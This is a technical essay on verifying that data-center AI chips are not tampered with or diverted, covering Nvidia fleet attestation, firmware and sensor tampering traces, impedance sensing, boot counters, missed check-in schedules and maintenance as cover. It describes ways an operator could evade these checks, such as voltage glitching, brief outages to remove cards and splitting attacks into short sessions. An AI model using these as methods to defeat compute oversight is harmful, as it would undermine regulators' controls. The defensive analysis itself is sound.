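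Nvidia presents the dashboard as a tool for customers and describes its own use of the data in terms of anonymous faults. This leaves it unclear whether Nvidia's staff may examine a named customer's fleet or pass the records to BIS without the customer's agreement.

A customer can download its inventory as a CSV file and edit it before giving it to an auditor, so the auditor should get the records directly from Nvidia's servers. This already looks feasible, because version 1.6 of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* made all the service's data available through the API, and a customer could give the auditor access. The auditor would then know that the customer had not edited the records, although the telemetry might have been false when it reached Nvidia.

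### Adapting the service to a hostile operator

Some of the necessary changes are administrative. As a condition of sale, Nvidia could require operators to run signed checks at a minimum frequency and forbid them to switch the checks off. It could report failed and overdue checks to the regulator as well as the customer, and keep the signed reports so that an investigator could see which measurement was wrong.

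The verifier would also need a list of the chips that should be reporting, since the dashboard shows only enrolled machines. It could build one by matching the identities in signed reports against sales records. This might be laborious, because Nvidia's chips often pass through server makers and resellers, but it would expose a buyer who enrolled only 500 of 2,000 chips. This matching and compulsory daily attestation together seem the most useful early step, because they need no new hardware on Blackwell and later chips.

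Other changes need engineering:

- Nvidia would have to extend the service's attestation to Hopper chips, which can already produce signed reports, and to machines in confidential mode.
- The GPU would have to sign its own power, temperature and clock readings before they reached the driver. Otherwise a modified agent could keep inventing them.
- Any location estimate would have to time an answer that the GPU had signed.

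The contractual changes work only as long as the operator wants something more from Nvidia. A neocloud that hopes to buy the next generation of chips has a strong reason to keep reporting. An operator that already has all the chips it expects to get could uninstall the agent and lose little except Nvidia's support, because the service cannot switch the chips off.

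## What a tampered accelerator would show

Compulsory daily reports would help only if tampering changed something in them. A trace could appear in the signed report, the unsigned telemetry or the chip's behavior, meaning its speed, whether its outputs are correct and whether it still operates within its limits. Some traces are permanent, while others disappear when the chip restarts. There seems to be no published study in which researchers tamper with data-center accelerators in a range of ways and record the results, so most of what follows is based on how the chips work and on experiments with other hardware.

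### Firmware and debug access

Altered firmware written to the card's storage loads at every start, so the measurement stays wrong until someone restores the approved version. Code injected into the memory of a running chip disappears at the next restart and may never affect a report.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe voltage glitching, a common way to bypass verified boot. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes. The attack has to succeed every time the chip starts. Finding the right moment usually takes many attempts, and a failed attempt probably causes another restart, which a boot counter could record.

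The effect on telemetry depends on what the new firmware is for. Firmware that removes a power limit would raise the chip's power draw and temperature, but firmware that ignores an expired license might change neither. In that case, the clearest sign would be that the chip kept working after it should have stopped.

A downgrade puts an old version number in the signed report. Some devices have rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne describe as a minimum version number in secure memory. The device refuses to run anything older. Without this protection, an operator could run an old version, exploit its flaws and then reinstall the current one. No evidence of the downgrade would remain unless the chip had logged it.

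Debug access lets engineers read and alter a chip's internal state while it runs. Nvidia's detailed attestation results include the debug status, so a report that hasn't been falsified should show whether a GPU has debugging enabled. If an attacker had to blow a fuse to get access, that would leave a permanent trace. A temporary debug mode might end at the next restart, and the attacker might use it to overwrite the reported status.

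### Sensors, voltage and clocks

A disconnected temperature sensor would give no reading or an impossible one. A careful attacker would replace it with a component that gives a constant, plausible value. A constant reading could still look odd next to the other telemetry, since a chip should get hotter when it goes from idle to drawing hundreds of watts. The signed report would not change, because it contains no sensor readings.

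Sustained changes to voltage or clock speed should appear in telemetry if the host passes it on unaltered. A glitch is far too short to show up in telemetry that arrives once a minute. Neither kind of change usually lasts through a restart, unless altered firmware or added hardware causes it again.

Running a chip outside its normal voltage or clock range can also cause arithmetic errors, which a verifier can look for without relying on sensors. Suppose the chip multiplies two matrices *A* and *B* and returns *C*. The verifier picks a random vector *x* and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. The two will very probably differ by more than rounding error if *C* is wrong. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, this check takes about 3*n*² multiplications, compared with *n*³ to recompute the product by the standard method.

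*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) reports a random check of this general kind on 139,264 matrix products on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The checks ran while the card was cold, after prolonged heating and during abrupt changes in current. The card was in a rented cloud machine, where the customer had no permission to set the power limit, lock the clocks or lower the core voltage. A data-center operator normally has some of these permissions, and using them within the manufacturer's limits isn't tampering. The check also cannot detect an altered chip that calculates correctly.

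### Added hardware, opened packages and moved chips

An attacker might solder a resistor into a power line to measure the chip's power use and infer its keys, or tap a memory bus, the wires that carry data to and from memory. On accelerators such as the H100, the main memory sits beside the processor inside the package, so tapping that bus generally means opening the package. The connection to the host is easier to reach. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify data that an outside device reads from the accelerator's memory over this connection. None of these attacks changes the firmware, so the hashes stay the same.

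Opening the package may take little work. In flip-chip packages, which are standard for high-performance processors, the transistors face the circuit board and the back of the silicon faces the heat sink. Mosavirik and Tajik explain in *BackMon* that an attacker with a laser or a sensitive camera may only have to remove the heat sink to reach the transistors through the silicon. The chip might run slightly hotter after reassembly if the heat sink fits less well. The physical change persists through restarts, but current reports include no measurement of it.

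Moving an unaltered chip to another server changes the host details in the telemetry but not the chip's signed report. Signed evidence from the new server's network adapters could show that the chip has different neighbors. Most of these traces disappear when the chip returns to its old server. Moving the chip requires cutting the power, which causes at least one restart.

### Traces by type of tampering

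In this table, "demonstrated" means someone has shown the effect in an experiment, possibly on a different kind of chip. "Inferred" means the effect follows from how the hardware works, and "unknown" means there is little basis for a prediction.

| Tampering | Signed report | Telemetry | Behavior | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | Wrong measurement, if the measuring code is intact (inferred) | More power or heat, if the firmware lifts a limit (inferred) | May ignore limits (inferred) | Lasts if in storage, vanishes if only in memory (inferred) |
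| Downgraded firmware | Old version number (inferred) | Unknown | Old flaws return (inferred) | Lasts until someone reinstalls the current version (inferred) |
| Debug access | Debug status changes (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown | Lasts if it needs a fuse, otherwise may vanish (inferred) |
| Disabled sensor | No change (inferred) | Missing, constant or inconsistent readings (inferred) | May fail to slow down when hot (inferred) | Lasts while disconnected (inferred) |
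| Brief voltage glitch | No change, unless it lets in altered firmware (inferred) | Too short to appear (inferred) | Skipped security check (demonstrated) | Vanishes, except from a boot counter (inferred) |
| Sustained voltage or clock change | No change (inferred) | Unusual readings (inferred) | Different speed, possible errors (inferred) | Usually vanishes (inferred) |
| Hardware added to the board | No change today (inferred); an impedance sensor could add a trace (demonstrated) | Unknown | Usually none (inferred) | Lasts until removal, perhaps longer (inferred) |
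| Hardware added to the memory bus | No change today (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown | Lasts until removal (inferred) |
| Opened package | No change today (inferred); an impedance sensor could add a trace (demonstrated) | Perhaps higher temperatures (inferred) | Unknown | Lasts (inferred) |
| Chip moved to another server | Passes (inferred) | Host details change (inferred) | Reply times may change (inferred) | Lasts until the chip returns (inferred) |

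### Putting physical sensors into a signed report

A signed report can reveal physical tampering only if a sensor sends its readings directly to the chip's security processor. The processor would add the reading, or a record of any alarm, to the report before signing it.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recommends tamper-resistant ways of reading sensors because the operator currently controls the software that reads on-chip telemetry. In its experiment, a verifier's current probe on the power supply of a single GPU recorded 1,610 traces, 680 of them adversarial, from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. The experiment aimed to identify what the GPU was running, so it shows that an independent power measurement is feasible but not that it would reveal tampering. The probe would also need its own protection.

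A sensor also needs a memory. Drilling into an enclosure might take a minute, and the next report might not be due until tomorrow. The sensor therefore has to store its alarm where cutting the power cannot erase it, and it needs a battery to keep working while the chip is off. Petrie and Aarne discuss several kinds:

- A mesh is a fine conductor that winds through the walls of an enclosure. Drilling or cutting changes its resistance or its capacitance (its ability to store charge).
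- Voltage detectors look for glitches. Temperature detectors look for unusual heat or cold, and for unusually fast changes.
- Light detectors should stay dark inside a sealed package, so light suggests that someone has opened it or aimed a laser at it. An attacker can get around a simple one by working in a dark room.
- Radio antennas inside a metal case measure how signals reflect within it, and a foreign object changes the reflections.

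*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) proposed the radio method, which can cover a large, complicated machine with a few antennas. Petrie and Aarne point out that its tests used only metal probes. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues list other weaknesses: attackers can manipulate the signals, noise makes the readings less reliable, and regulations limit the use of wide radio bands. They added a surface that electronically changes how it reflects radio waves, and reported better sensitivity and robustness in experiments.

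When a sensor triggers, the chip could delete its keys or disable itself permanently. This would leave lasting evidence of a brief event, but a false alarm would do the same damage to a chip nobody had tampered with. Another option is to derive the chip's key from the electrical properties of its enclosure, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key and the chip can no longer sign anything. This method needs no battery, but deriving the key might take seconds, while Petrie and Aarne expect active sensors to respond in roughly milliseconds.

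Cooling is the main obstacle to enclosing accelerators, since Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure wall between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. For a larger enclosure around both, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the air holes with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside. Enclosing a whole server or rack would be simpler, but the more chips an enclosure contains, the more often it would have to be opened for repairs.

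Enclosures of this kind have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

### Measuring electrical impedance

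Impedance sensing can detect tampering without an enclosure. Impedance is how strongly a circuit opposes a changing current, and every component and wire that carries power to a chip contributes to it. Adding a probe or removing a component therefore changes the impedance. Large parts of the circuit board affect it most at low frequencies, while small structures in the package and silicon affect it most at high frequencies, so a sensor that tests many frequencies can detect different kinds of tampering.

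In *ImpedanceVerif*, Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023) built such a sensor inside a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. One part of the sensor switches a current on and off at a chosen frequency. Another part, a loop of logic gates called a ring oscillator, runs more slowly when the voltage falls. If the current rises by Δ*I* and the voltage drops by Δ*V*, the size of the impedance is about Δ*V*/Δ*I*.

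Suppose the supply is 1 volt and the oscillator slows from 500 to 490 megahertz when the current rises by half an amp. That 2% slowdown means the voltage has dropped by about 0.02 volts, so the impedance is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 ohms, or 40 milliohms. The sensor repeats this measurement at 152 frequencies, which takes seconds.

The team measured each board 105 times, changed something, and measured it another 105 times. The table gives the largest shift in average impedance at any frequency.

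| Change to the board | Largest shift (milliohms) |
|---|---|
| None, measured again on another day | 1.67 |
| Three 470-nanofarad capacitors removed | 3.83 |
| Eight 47-nanofarad capacitors removed | 5.95 |
| Electromagnetic probe held near the package, without touching it | 13.65 |
| Package partly polished away | 18.49 |
| Resistor added to the power line | 52.08 |

A single threshold on the statistical distance between the two sets of measurements separated every change in the table from the untouched board without a false alarm. These results are promising but don't establish a detection rate. Measuring one board 105 times shows that the sensor is consistent on that board, and the team used only a few boards. Even a test on 100 untouched boards with no false alarms would show only that the false-alarm rate was probably below about 3%, and a 3% rate would be far too high for a fleet of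 100,000 chips. Mosavirik and colleagues call their work a first step and do not claim that the method is complete or error-free.

*BackMon* applied the method to a newer FPGA in a flip-chip package. Mosavirik and Tajik switched off its fan, then removed the fan, the finned heat sink and the heat spreader, and took 110 measurements at each stage. They did this at four temperatures from −5 to 45°C. At 25°C, measurements of the untouched device differed by at most 2.12 milliohms between two days. At all four temperatures, every stage of tampering was clearly distinguishable from day-to-day variation in a middle band of frequencies. They had no machine for polishing silicon, so they could only predict that the sensor would detect polishing.

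The first stage is a problem for data centers because switching off the fan was enough to shift the impedance, so an ordinary fan failure could look like the start of an attack. Removing the heat spreader also produced a smaller shift at 45°C than at −5°C, which suggests that its removal would be harder to detect on chips that run hot.

*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) used hardware closer in structure to an AI accelerator. The FPGA consists of several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, on a shared base called an interposer, with high-bandwidth memory in the same package. A sensor in one chiplet tested its neighbors through the power supply they share. With 500 measurements per condition, it distinguished an encryption circuit from a version with a hidden addition that leaks the key. With 1,000 measurements, it distinguished 129 connections through the interposer from 133.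 Comparisons between identical circuits stayed below the alarm threshold. However, the team made all these changes by reconfiguring the FPGA, not by physically tampering with the package.

None of these impedance experiments used an AI accelerator, and the results may not transfer well. Researchers can load a sensor into an FPGA as a new configuration, but a GPU's circuits are fixed, so the manufacturer would have to design the sensor into a future chip. An accelerator under load also causes large swings in its own supply voltage, which add noise to the measurement. Mosavirik and colleagues suggest measuring while other components are idle, for example before the system starts up, or raising the detection threshold. Measuring only at startup would miss a probe attached later and removed before the next restart. A higher threshold would miss more small changes, such as the missing capacitors.

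### Event logs and boot counters

Many traces in the table vanish because the chip keeps no history. A tamper-evident log would keep one by linking each entry to the one before. When event *e* occurs, the chip hashes it together with the previous hash: *h*(new) = Hash(*h*(old), *e*). The chip includes the latest hash in its signed report, and the host sends the log. The verifier recomputes the chain from the log and compares the result with the signed value. If the operator has deleted or edited an entry, the two will not match. The log can sit on an untrusted disk, since only the latest hash needs protection.

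An attacker might instead restore an old copy of both the log and the hash. A verifier that remembers the last hash it received can catch this, because any later log should contain all the entries that hash covers. A monotonic counter, a number that the hardware can only increase, also helps. O'Gara and colleagues list such counters among the components for hardware-based verification. One example is a boot counter, which goes up by one each time the chip starts.

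Suppose a chip reports 41 boots on Monday and 42 on Tuesday, and the operator's record of one firmware update explains the increase. On Wednesday it reports 97, but the operator has recorded no more restarts. Someone may have spent the night trying to glitch the signature check, or a faulty power supply could have restarted the chip 55 times. The server's records might help to tell the two apart. A count that went down would be harder to explain innocently, because it would suggest that someone had reset or replaced the memory that holds the counter, or that another device was answering.

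An increase of one in the count can also matter, since anyone who opens the package or moves the card normally has to turn the chip off first. The count doesn't show how long the chip was off, so two minutes for an update would look the same as ten hours in a laboratory. A clock with its own battery could record that time. An operator could still tamper with the chip during scheduled maintenance, when a long shutdown would be expected.

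The attestation results Nvidia lists for a GPU don't include a boot count. Adding one to future reports should be much easier than adding a mesh or an impedance sensor, and existing chips might be able to keep a count if they have protected memory that firmware can update. A boot count would give a verifier evidence of repeated glitching and of unrecorded shutdowns, neither of which leaves a lasting record in current reports.

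### Recording a baseline

One firmware reference value serves every chip of the same model, but physical measurements need a separate baseline, a record of normal readings, for each board. Mosavirik and colleagues found that impedance differs slightly between untouched boards of the same kind. Impedance also varies with temperature, so each board may need several baselines.

It is hard to choose when to record the baseline readings. A baseline from the factory would be the most trustworthy, but server makers later mount the chip on another board and attach its cooling, which would probably change the readings. A baseline from the finished server would be more accurate, but by then the chip may have passed through several companies and reached the operator. If someone has already tampered with the chip, the baseline will include the alteration. The same problem arises when a heat sink is replaced,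 because Mosavirik and Tajik expect that even gluing the original one back on would leave a different signature. The verifier would then need a new baseline, and an operator could use a routine repair to hide an earlier change.

The verifier could check a sample of chips before recording baselines. *Silicon Echoes* (2023) notes that invasive inspection can detect hidden alterations with confidence but is slow and expensive and destroys the chip. If 1% of the chips in a shipment are altered, a random sample of 100 misses all of them about 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5%. Destroying 300 accelerators to check a large shipment would be expensive, though perhaps acceptable under a treaty.

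Less destructive checks also exist. *PDNPulse* (2022) uses an external probe to find anomalies in a circuit board's power network, so the board needs no built-in sensor. An inspector could use such a probe when recording the baseline. *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024) tries to avoid the need for known-good reference chips. It uses coils in the chip's upper metal layers to pick up electromagnetic signs of malicious circuits while the chip runs. The manufacturer would have to build in those coils, so a buyer who distrusted the manufacturer would gain little.

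A remote verifier also has to prevent the operator from replaying old sensor readings. In *ChipletQuake*, the verifier chooses at random which current sources to switch on, which sensors to read and which frequencies to test. Choosing three of 32 sources and four of 32 sensors gives about 178 million combinations, before counting the choice of frequencies. But the verifier can use only combinations whose baselines it recorded in advance. One new challenge a day for five years would require more than 1,800 baselines for every chip.

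### When tampering leaves no trace

Even with physical sensors, an attacker could control the component that measures or signs. Mosavirik and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the impedance sensor itself, but a state that can edit circuits might be able to. Separate sensors that report to separate processors would make the attack harder, because the attacker would have to falsify all their readings consistently.

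Sensors can also miss some changes. The FPGA board in *ImpedanceVerif* has separate power supplies for its core and its external connections, and a sensor on one cannot detect changes to the other, so a large accelerator board would probably need several sensors. An attacker might also undo a change well enough to stay below the detection threshold. Mosavirik and colleagues think this would be very hard, because even resoldering the same part changes its electrical properties, but they did not test it.

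The most serious case may be an attack on a chip that is switched off. Mosavirik and colleagues exclude attackers who read such a chip's memory with an electron microscope, because their sensor works only while the chip is on. An attacker who copied the attestation key this way could also fake the boot count, sensor readings and log in every later report.

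## Missed check-ins as evidence of tampering

A chip that is switched off cannot record an attack or report to the verifier. If a laboratory needs ten hours to copy the chip's attestation key, the chip will miss every check-in due during that time. A missed check-in could therefore reveal an attack that leaves no trace in the chip's later reports.

### The offline-time argument

Suppose every invasive attack takes a chip offline for at least some minimum time, and only the chip can sign its own check-ins. If the time between check-ins is shorter than that minimum, the chip will miss at least one during an attack. Copying the key doesn't let the attacker replace the missed check-in, because its deadline passes before the attacker can sign with the key.

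Researchers on wireless sensors had already treated a device's absence as a sign that it had been stolen. In *DARPA*, Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016) combined this idea with remote attestation. (The name stands for "Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks" and is unrelated to the US defense agency.) They estimate that attacks which involve opening the chip's package take several hours to weeks. Some of these attacks use fine needles to read signals from the wiring while the chip runs, but the attacker must first switch the chip off to open it.

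As *slimIoT* (2018) notes, the approach depends on knowing in advance the minimum time an attack takes. That minimum must hold for the fastest capable attacker, and nobody seems to have published one for a data-center accelerator. A state could practice on spare chips until it needed the target chip for only the last few steps of the attack.

### Heartbeats in DARPA

Ibrahim and colleagues designed DARPA for networks of small embedded devices, such as factory sensors, that nobody watches closely. The devices watch each other by exchanging heartbeats, which are short signed messages showing that the sender is present:

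1. At a fixed interval, each device signs a message containing its identity, the time and the number of the current round, and broadcasts it to its neighbors.
2. Each neighbor checks the signature and the time, logs the heartbeat and forwards it, until every device has heard from every other.
3. Each device closes the round after a short wait. Any device whose heartbeat has not arrived counts as absent.
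4. When the verifier next contacts the network, it sends a nonce and collects the signed logs.

If every log contains every heartbeat, no device was away long enough for a physical attack. This holds even if the attacker could have captured all but one of the devices, because the remaining device would have logged the others' absences.

A device can be away undetected for slightly longer than the heartbeat interval. The limit is *t* + 2*d* + *m*, where *t* is the interval, *d* is the largest difference between two devices' clocks and *m* is the longest time a message takes to arrive. With heartbeats every 300 seconds, clocks within one second of each other and messages that take up to two seconds to arrive, the limit is 304 seconds.

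Ibrahim and colleagues also found that malware on the other devices could defeat their first design by tampering with those devices' clocks to hold a round open until the captured device returned. They therefore require a clock that software can read but not change.

The lighter version replaces the full logs with a single yes-or-no answer. In a simulation of 1,000 devices on very slow radio links, a round took about 13 seconds. The verifier learns that some device was absent but not which one, so one lost message is enough to put the whole network under suspicion. Ibrahim and colleagues accept such false alarms because their priority was to avoid missing an attack.

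### Expiring keys in SCAPI, and later designs

In DARPA, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of devices. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser, Gabmeyer and colleagues, 2017) avoids this growth by replacing the individual heartbeats with a shared secret that keeps expiring. *Advanced Remote Attestation Protocols for Embedded Systems* (Kohnhäuser, 2019) describes the more developed version, SCAPI.

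In each period, one device, the leader, creates the network's key for the next period. A neighbor gets the new key only by proving that it holds the current one, and then passes the new key on in the same way. A device that is offline for a whole period misses a key, so it can't obtain any later ones. Healthy devices stop communicating with it, and it drops out of the next attestation report.

The period can be at most half the minimum attack time, because each device stores both the current key and the next one. Suppose someone seizes a device in period 5, when it may already hold the key for period 6. If the attack takes at least two periods, it ends in period 7 or later, after both keys have expired. A faster attacker could extract a key that still worked and use it to rejoin the network.

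Kohnhäuser simulated networks of up to several million devices, using delays measured on cheap microcontrollers. Distributing a new key to 500,000 devices took less than 2.4 seconds, and in one layout each device sent an average of 182 bytes per update. A report that identified every healthy device took 158 seconds. SCAPI can produce such a report only if more than half of the network is healthy.

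False alarms were more of a problem when the devices moved. In a simulation with devices moving around a square kilometer, SCAPI first wrongly flagged a device after an average of 2.5 days with 35 devices and 72.8 days with 55. The usual cause was a single device that met no others in time to get the new key. Accelerators stay in their racks, but they can also lose contact for reasons other than tampering.

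Kohnhäuser's next protocol, PASTA, has no permanent leader and times each device's absence separately. A device becomes suspect once the full minimum attack time has passed since it last took part, so it gets twice as long to report as in SCAPI for the same level of security.

*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 protocols for attesting groups of devices. It found three ways to detect physical attacks from a device's absence: heartbeats, regularly updated secrets and frequent attestation. Some designs combine them. In HolA (2022), for example, heartbeats start only after a device misses an attestation, and continue until it answers or has been absent long enough to have been physically attacked.

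Frequent attestation is probably the best fit for AI chips. Much of the design of DARPA and SCAPI is aimed at saving power and radio messages, but accelerators have plenty of power and bandwidth. Each one can report directly to a central server, which can then identify which chip is missing. The server also replaces the last honest device that DARPA relies on, so the method still works if the operator attacks every chip on the site.

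### How long an absence can escape notice

Suppose each chip must check in every *T* hours, and the verifier tolerates *k* consecutive misses but raises an alarm if the next check-in is also missed.

The operator's best plan is to remove the chip just after a check-in. The chip then misses the check-ins due at *T*, 2*T*, 3*T* and so on until it returns. It misses a (*k* + 1)th check-in only if it is still away at time (*k* + 1)*T*, so an absence is certain to raise an alarm only if it lasts at least that long. If the verifier accepts late answers, the grace period adds to this minimum.

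An absence shorter than *kT* never raises an alarm, because the chip misses too few check-ins. Between *kT* and (*k* + 1)*T*, whether an absence raises an alarm depends on when it starts. An operator who knows the schedule can always choose a start time that avoids the alarm, so the verifier should assume that these absences go undetected too.

Nvidia's fleet service performs attestation every 24 hours by default, and the interval can be set as short as five minutes. With daily check-ins and no tolerated misses, a ten-hour attack can fit between two check-ins, but a 30-hour attack cannot. If the verifier tolerates one miss, even the 30-hour attack can go undetected, because only absences of 48 hours or more are certain to raise an alarm. With five-minute check-ins, the verifier could tolerate 11 misses in a row and still detect any absence of an hour or more.

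Unpredictable check-ins would be harder to plan around. Ahmadi and colleagues describe protocols that choose attestation times at random so that malware can't delete itself just beforehand. If a verifier challenged each chip at random moments, on average once every 24 hours, a ten-hour absence would have a 34% chance of including at least one challenge. Under a fixed daily schedule, a careful operator could fit the same absence between check-ins with no risk of missing one. But random challenges alone would not guarantee that long absences are caught, since about 5% of three-day absences would include no challenge. A verifier could use both random and fixed challenges.

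### False alarms among 100,000 chips

Healthy chips also miss check-ins. If each check-in has a probability *p* = 0.001 of failing for an innocent reason, and failures are independent, then a run of *k* + 1 misses has a probability of about *p*^(*k* + 1). Multiplying this by the number of check-ins per day gives the expected number of false alarms per day. A fleet of 100,000 chips makes 100,000 check-ins a day if each chip checks in daily, and 28.8 million if each checks in every five minutes.

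| Interval | Alarm at | Absence certain to raise an alarm | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1st miss | 24 hours | 100 a day |
| 24 hours | 2nd miss | 48 hours | One every 10 days |
| 24 hours | 3rd miss | 72 hours | One every 27 years |
| 5 minutes | 1st miss | 5 minutes | 28,800 a day |
| 5 minutes | 2nd miss | 10 minutes | 29 a day |
| 5 minutes | 3rd miss | 15 minutes | One every 35 days |
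| 5 minutes | 4th miss | 20 minutes | One every 95 years |

On these assumptions, five-minute check-ins with an alarm at the fourth miss detect much shorter absences and cause fewer false alarms than daily check-ins with an alarm at the third.

However, the assumption that misses are independent is badly wrong. If a chip misses a check-in because a network switch has failed, it will probably miss the next one five minutes later, and so will its neighbors. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread over 20 sites of 5,000, and all the misses come from one network outage per site per year. If each outage lasts about 8.8 hours, or 0.1% of a year, the average miss probability is still 0.001, but every chip at the site misses at least 105 five-minute check-ins in a row. The rule that was supposed to cause one false alarm every 95 years then causes 100,000 a year, in 20 bursts of 5,000. With daily check-ins,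 a chip would miss at most one per outage, so these outages would never trigger an alarm that requires two misses in a row.

The verifier could avoid these alarms by waiting about nine hours before raising one, but then it could miss any shorter attack. The wait has to be longer than ordinary outages and shorter than the fastest attack, which is impossible if outages last nine hours and an attack takes six.

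A better approach is to treat 5,000 simultaneous misses as one incident. Investigating 20 incidents a year is manageable, but an operator could deliberately disconnect a site and remove three cards during the outage, when nobody expects reports. Ibrahim and colleagues exclude attacks that disrupt the network because their attacker wants to stay hidden. However, an operator can disrupt its own network and stay hidden, because the outage looks like an ordinary fault.

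During the outage, the chips on a site could keep exchanging signed heartbeats over the local network and give the verifier their logs afterwards. The logs would show that 4,997 chips were present throughout and three were not. This would need clocks that the host cannot change and firmware that, as far as is publicly known, doesn't exist today. Boot counters would be a simpler check, since losing only the network connection should not make a chip restart. But if the operator cut the power to the whole site, the heartbeats would stop and every boot count would rise.

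### Attacks that need little or no downtime

The guarantee covers only attacks that require a long absence. Ibrahim and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, in which the attacker infers a key from a running chip's power draw or radio emissions. They estimate that such attacks take between a few minutes and a day, and argue that someone would probably notice the bulky equipment. That is plausible in an office building, but in a data center only the operator's staff are likely to notice the equipment.

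An attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in running firmware without any downtime, and may need only a few restarts to glitch the voltage at startup. A three-minute restart can fit between check-ins that are five minutes apart. Boot counters and firmware measurements are more useful than missed check-ins for detecting these attacks.

Invasive attacks on accelerators may also need less downtime than usually estimated. Removing the heat sink may be enough to expose a flip-chip's transistors, and this probably takes much less time than dissolving a package. Finding and reading the key could still take many hours.

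An attacker might also divide the work into short sessions. The (*k* + 1)*T* condition limits each continuous absence but not the total. If the alarm comes at 20 minutes, the attacker could do ten hours of work in 31 sessions of just under 20 minutes each, reconnecting the chip for a check-in after each one. The chip would have to work between sessions, which may be impossible once someone has started cutting into it, but some chips still run after an attacker has opened them, as needle probing shows. The verifier can make splitting the work harder by also limiting each chip's total absence over a month, since few healthy chips would disappear 31 times.

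Missed check-ins can't reveal tampering that happens before a chip starts checking in. Someone who intercepts a chip between the factory and the data center can spend weeks on the attack, unless the manufacturer starts the check-in schedule before shipping and keeps the chip powered on the way.

### Maintenance and repair as cover

In the research protocols, the network's owner is the verifier and the attacker is an outsider. An owner who finds a device missing can ask colleagues whether they removed it for repair. With AI chips, the verifier has to ask the operator, who may be the attacker and can always give an innocent explanation.

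Innocent explanations for missed check-ins would often be true. If 2% of a 100,000-chip fleet needed physical repairs each year, about 2,000 chips would go offline for that reason alone, or five or six a day. An operator who wanted to copy one key would need to hide only one attack among those repairs.

The verifier could require advance notice of maintenance, including the chip's identity, the reason and the expected duration. Unannounced absences would then be rarer, so the verifier could investigate a larger share of them. It could also ask why one site needed ten times as many repairs as another, or why replacing a fan took 14 hours.

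An operator can announce a repair and then send the chip to a laboratory, so notice alone doesn't show what happens during the work. Inspectors could attend a random sample of announced repairs, chosen too late for the operator to change its plans. If they attended 5%, an operator who attacked 20 chips under cover of maintenance would have a 64% chance of facing at least one inspection, compared with 5% for an operator who attacked only one. Such inspections might deter someone who needed to alter thousands of chips, but probably not someone who needed a single key.

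Operators can't give advance notice of sudden failures, but they could be required to report them within a day and send the failed part to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would check that the fault was real and look for signs that someone had opened the chip package. Inspecting the package matters more, because a deliberately damaged chip would also have a real fault.

The verifier should probably record a silent chip as missing rather than compromised until it has an explanation. Ahmadi and colleagues found that some protocols treat the two alike, while *PADS* (2018) labels an unreachable device "Unknown" and reserves "Compromised" for one whose response shows the wrong software. This distinction avoids accusing an operator of tampering because of a broken cable. But a missing chip should not become trusted again just because it returns and passes attestation, since an attacker who has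 copied its key can return it with approved firmware. After a long unexplained absence, the verifier could require a physical inspection before trusting the chip again.

### Chips declared dead

An operator might also falsely report that a chip has burned out. This removes the chip from the list of expected check-ins, so its failure to check in no longer looks suspicious. The operator could then spend months extracting the chip's key, or keep using the chip in secret unless it needs a license that has expired.

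The verifier can respond to these two risks separately. To prevent secret use, it can require the operator to return the dead chip. A completely dead chip can't sign anything to prove its identity, and the operator could put that chip's serial number on a different broken card, so the manufacturer would have to identify the chip by physical features that are hard to copy.

An operator could copy a chip's key before returning the chip, so the manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate as soon as the operator reports that the chip has failed. An honest operator loses nothing. Any later report signed with that key would fail the certificate check and would be strong evidence of fraud, unless the operator had misdiagnosed the fault.

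If an operator refuses to return dead chips, the verifier can at least count them. A site that starts with 10,000 chips, loses 1% of that number each year and returns none will have 500 unreturned chips after five years.

### Substitutes for a missing chip

An operator could also try to have another device answer the missing chip's check-ins. If every chip has its own attestation key, another genuine chip can't do this, because its signature wouldn't match the missing chip's certificate.

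Shared keys would remove this protection. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of SIMPLE+, a protocol in which all devices share the same two keys, so an attacker who physically compromises one device can impersonate the whole network. An AI chip scheme that gave every chip in a server or batch the same key, perhaps to simplify record-keeping, would have the same weakness on a smaller scale.

If each chip has its own key, a substitute needs a copy of the missing chip's key. If the operator has to open the chip to copy the key, the chip cannot respond during that work. Afterwards, the substitute can answer every challenge on time, however long the real chip is missing. The verifier may therefore see only one missed check-in, or one short run of them.

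## Expiring licenses and usage reports

A missed check-in has no consequences for the operator unless somebody investigates it. With an expiring license, failing to check in does have consequences, because the chip stops or slows down unless an issuer, usually a regulator, renews the license. Commercial versions already exist. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses to unlock some of a chip's functions. Cisco licenses its network equipment similarly, and at sites without an internet connection, staff copy license details by hand between the product and Cisco's website.

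If a chip doesn't renew its license, it may be idle, dead, diverted to someone who can't get a license, or running without permission. How the license expires affects which of these is likely. If the license runs out after a set amount of computation, an idle chip can keep it for years, so a long gap between renewals may only mean the chip has little work. If it expires on a calendar date, even an idle chip has to renew, but the chip needs a clock that the operator can't set back. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a license with both limits.

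### The 2024 firmware design

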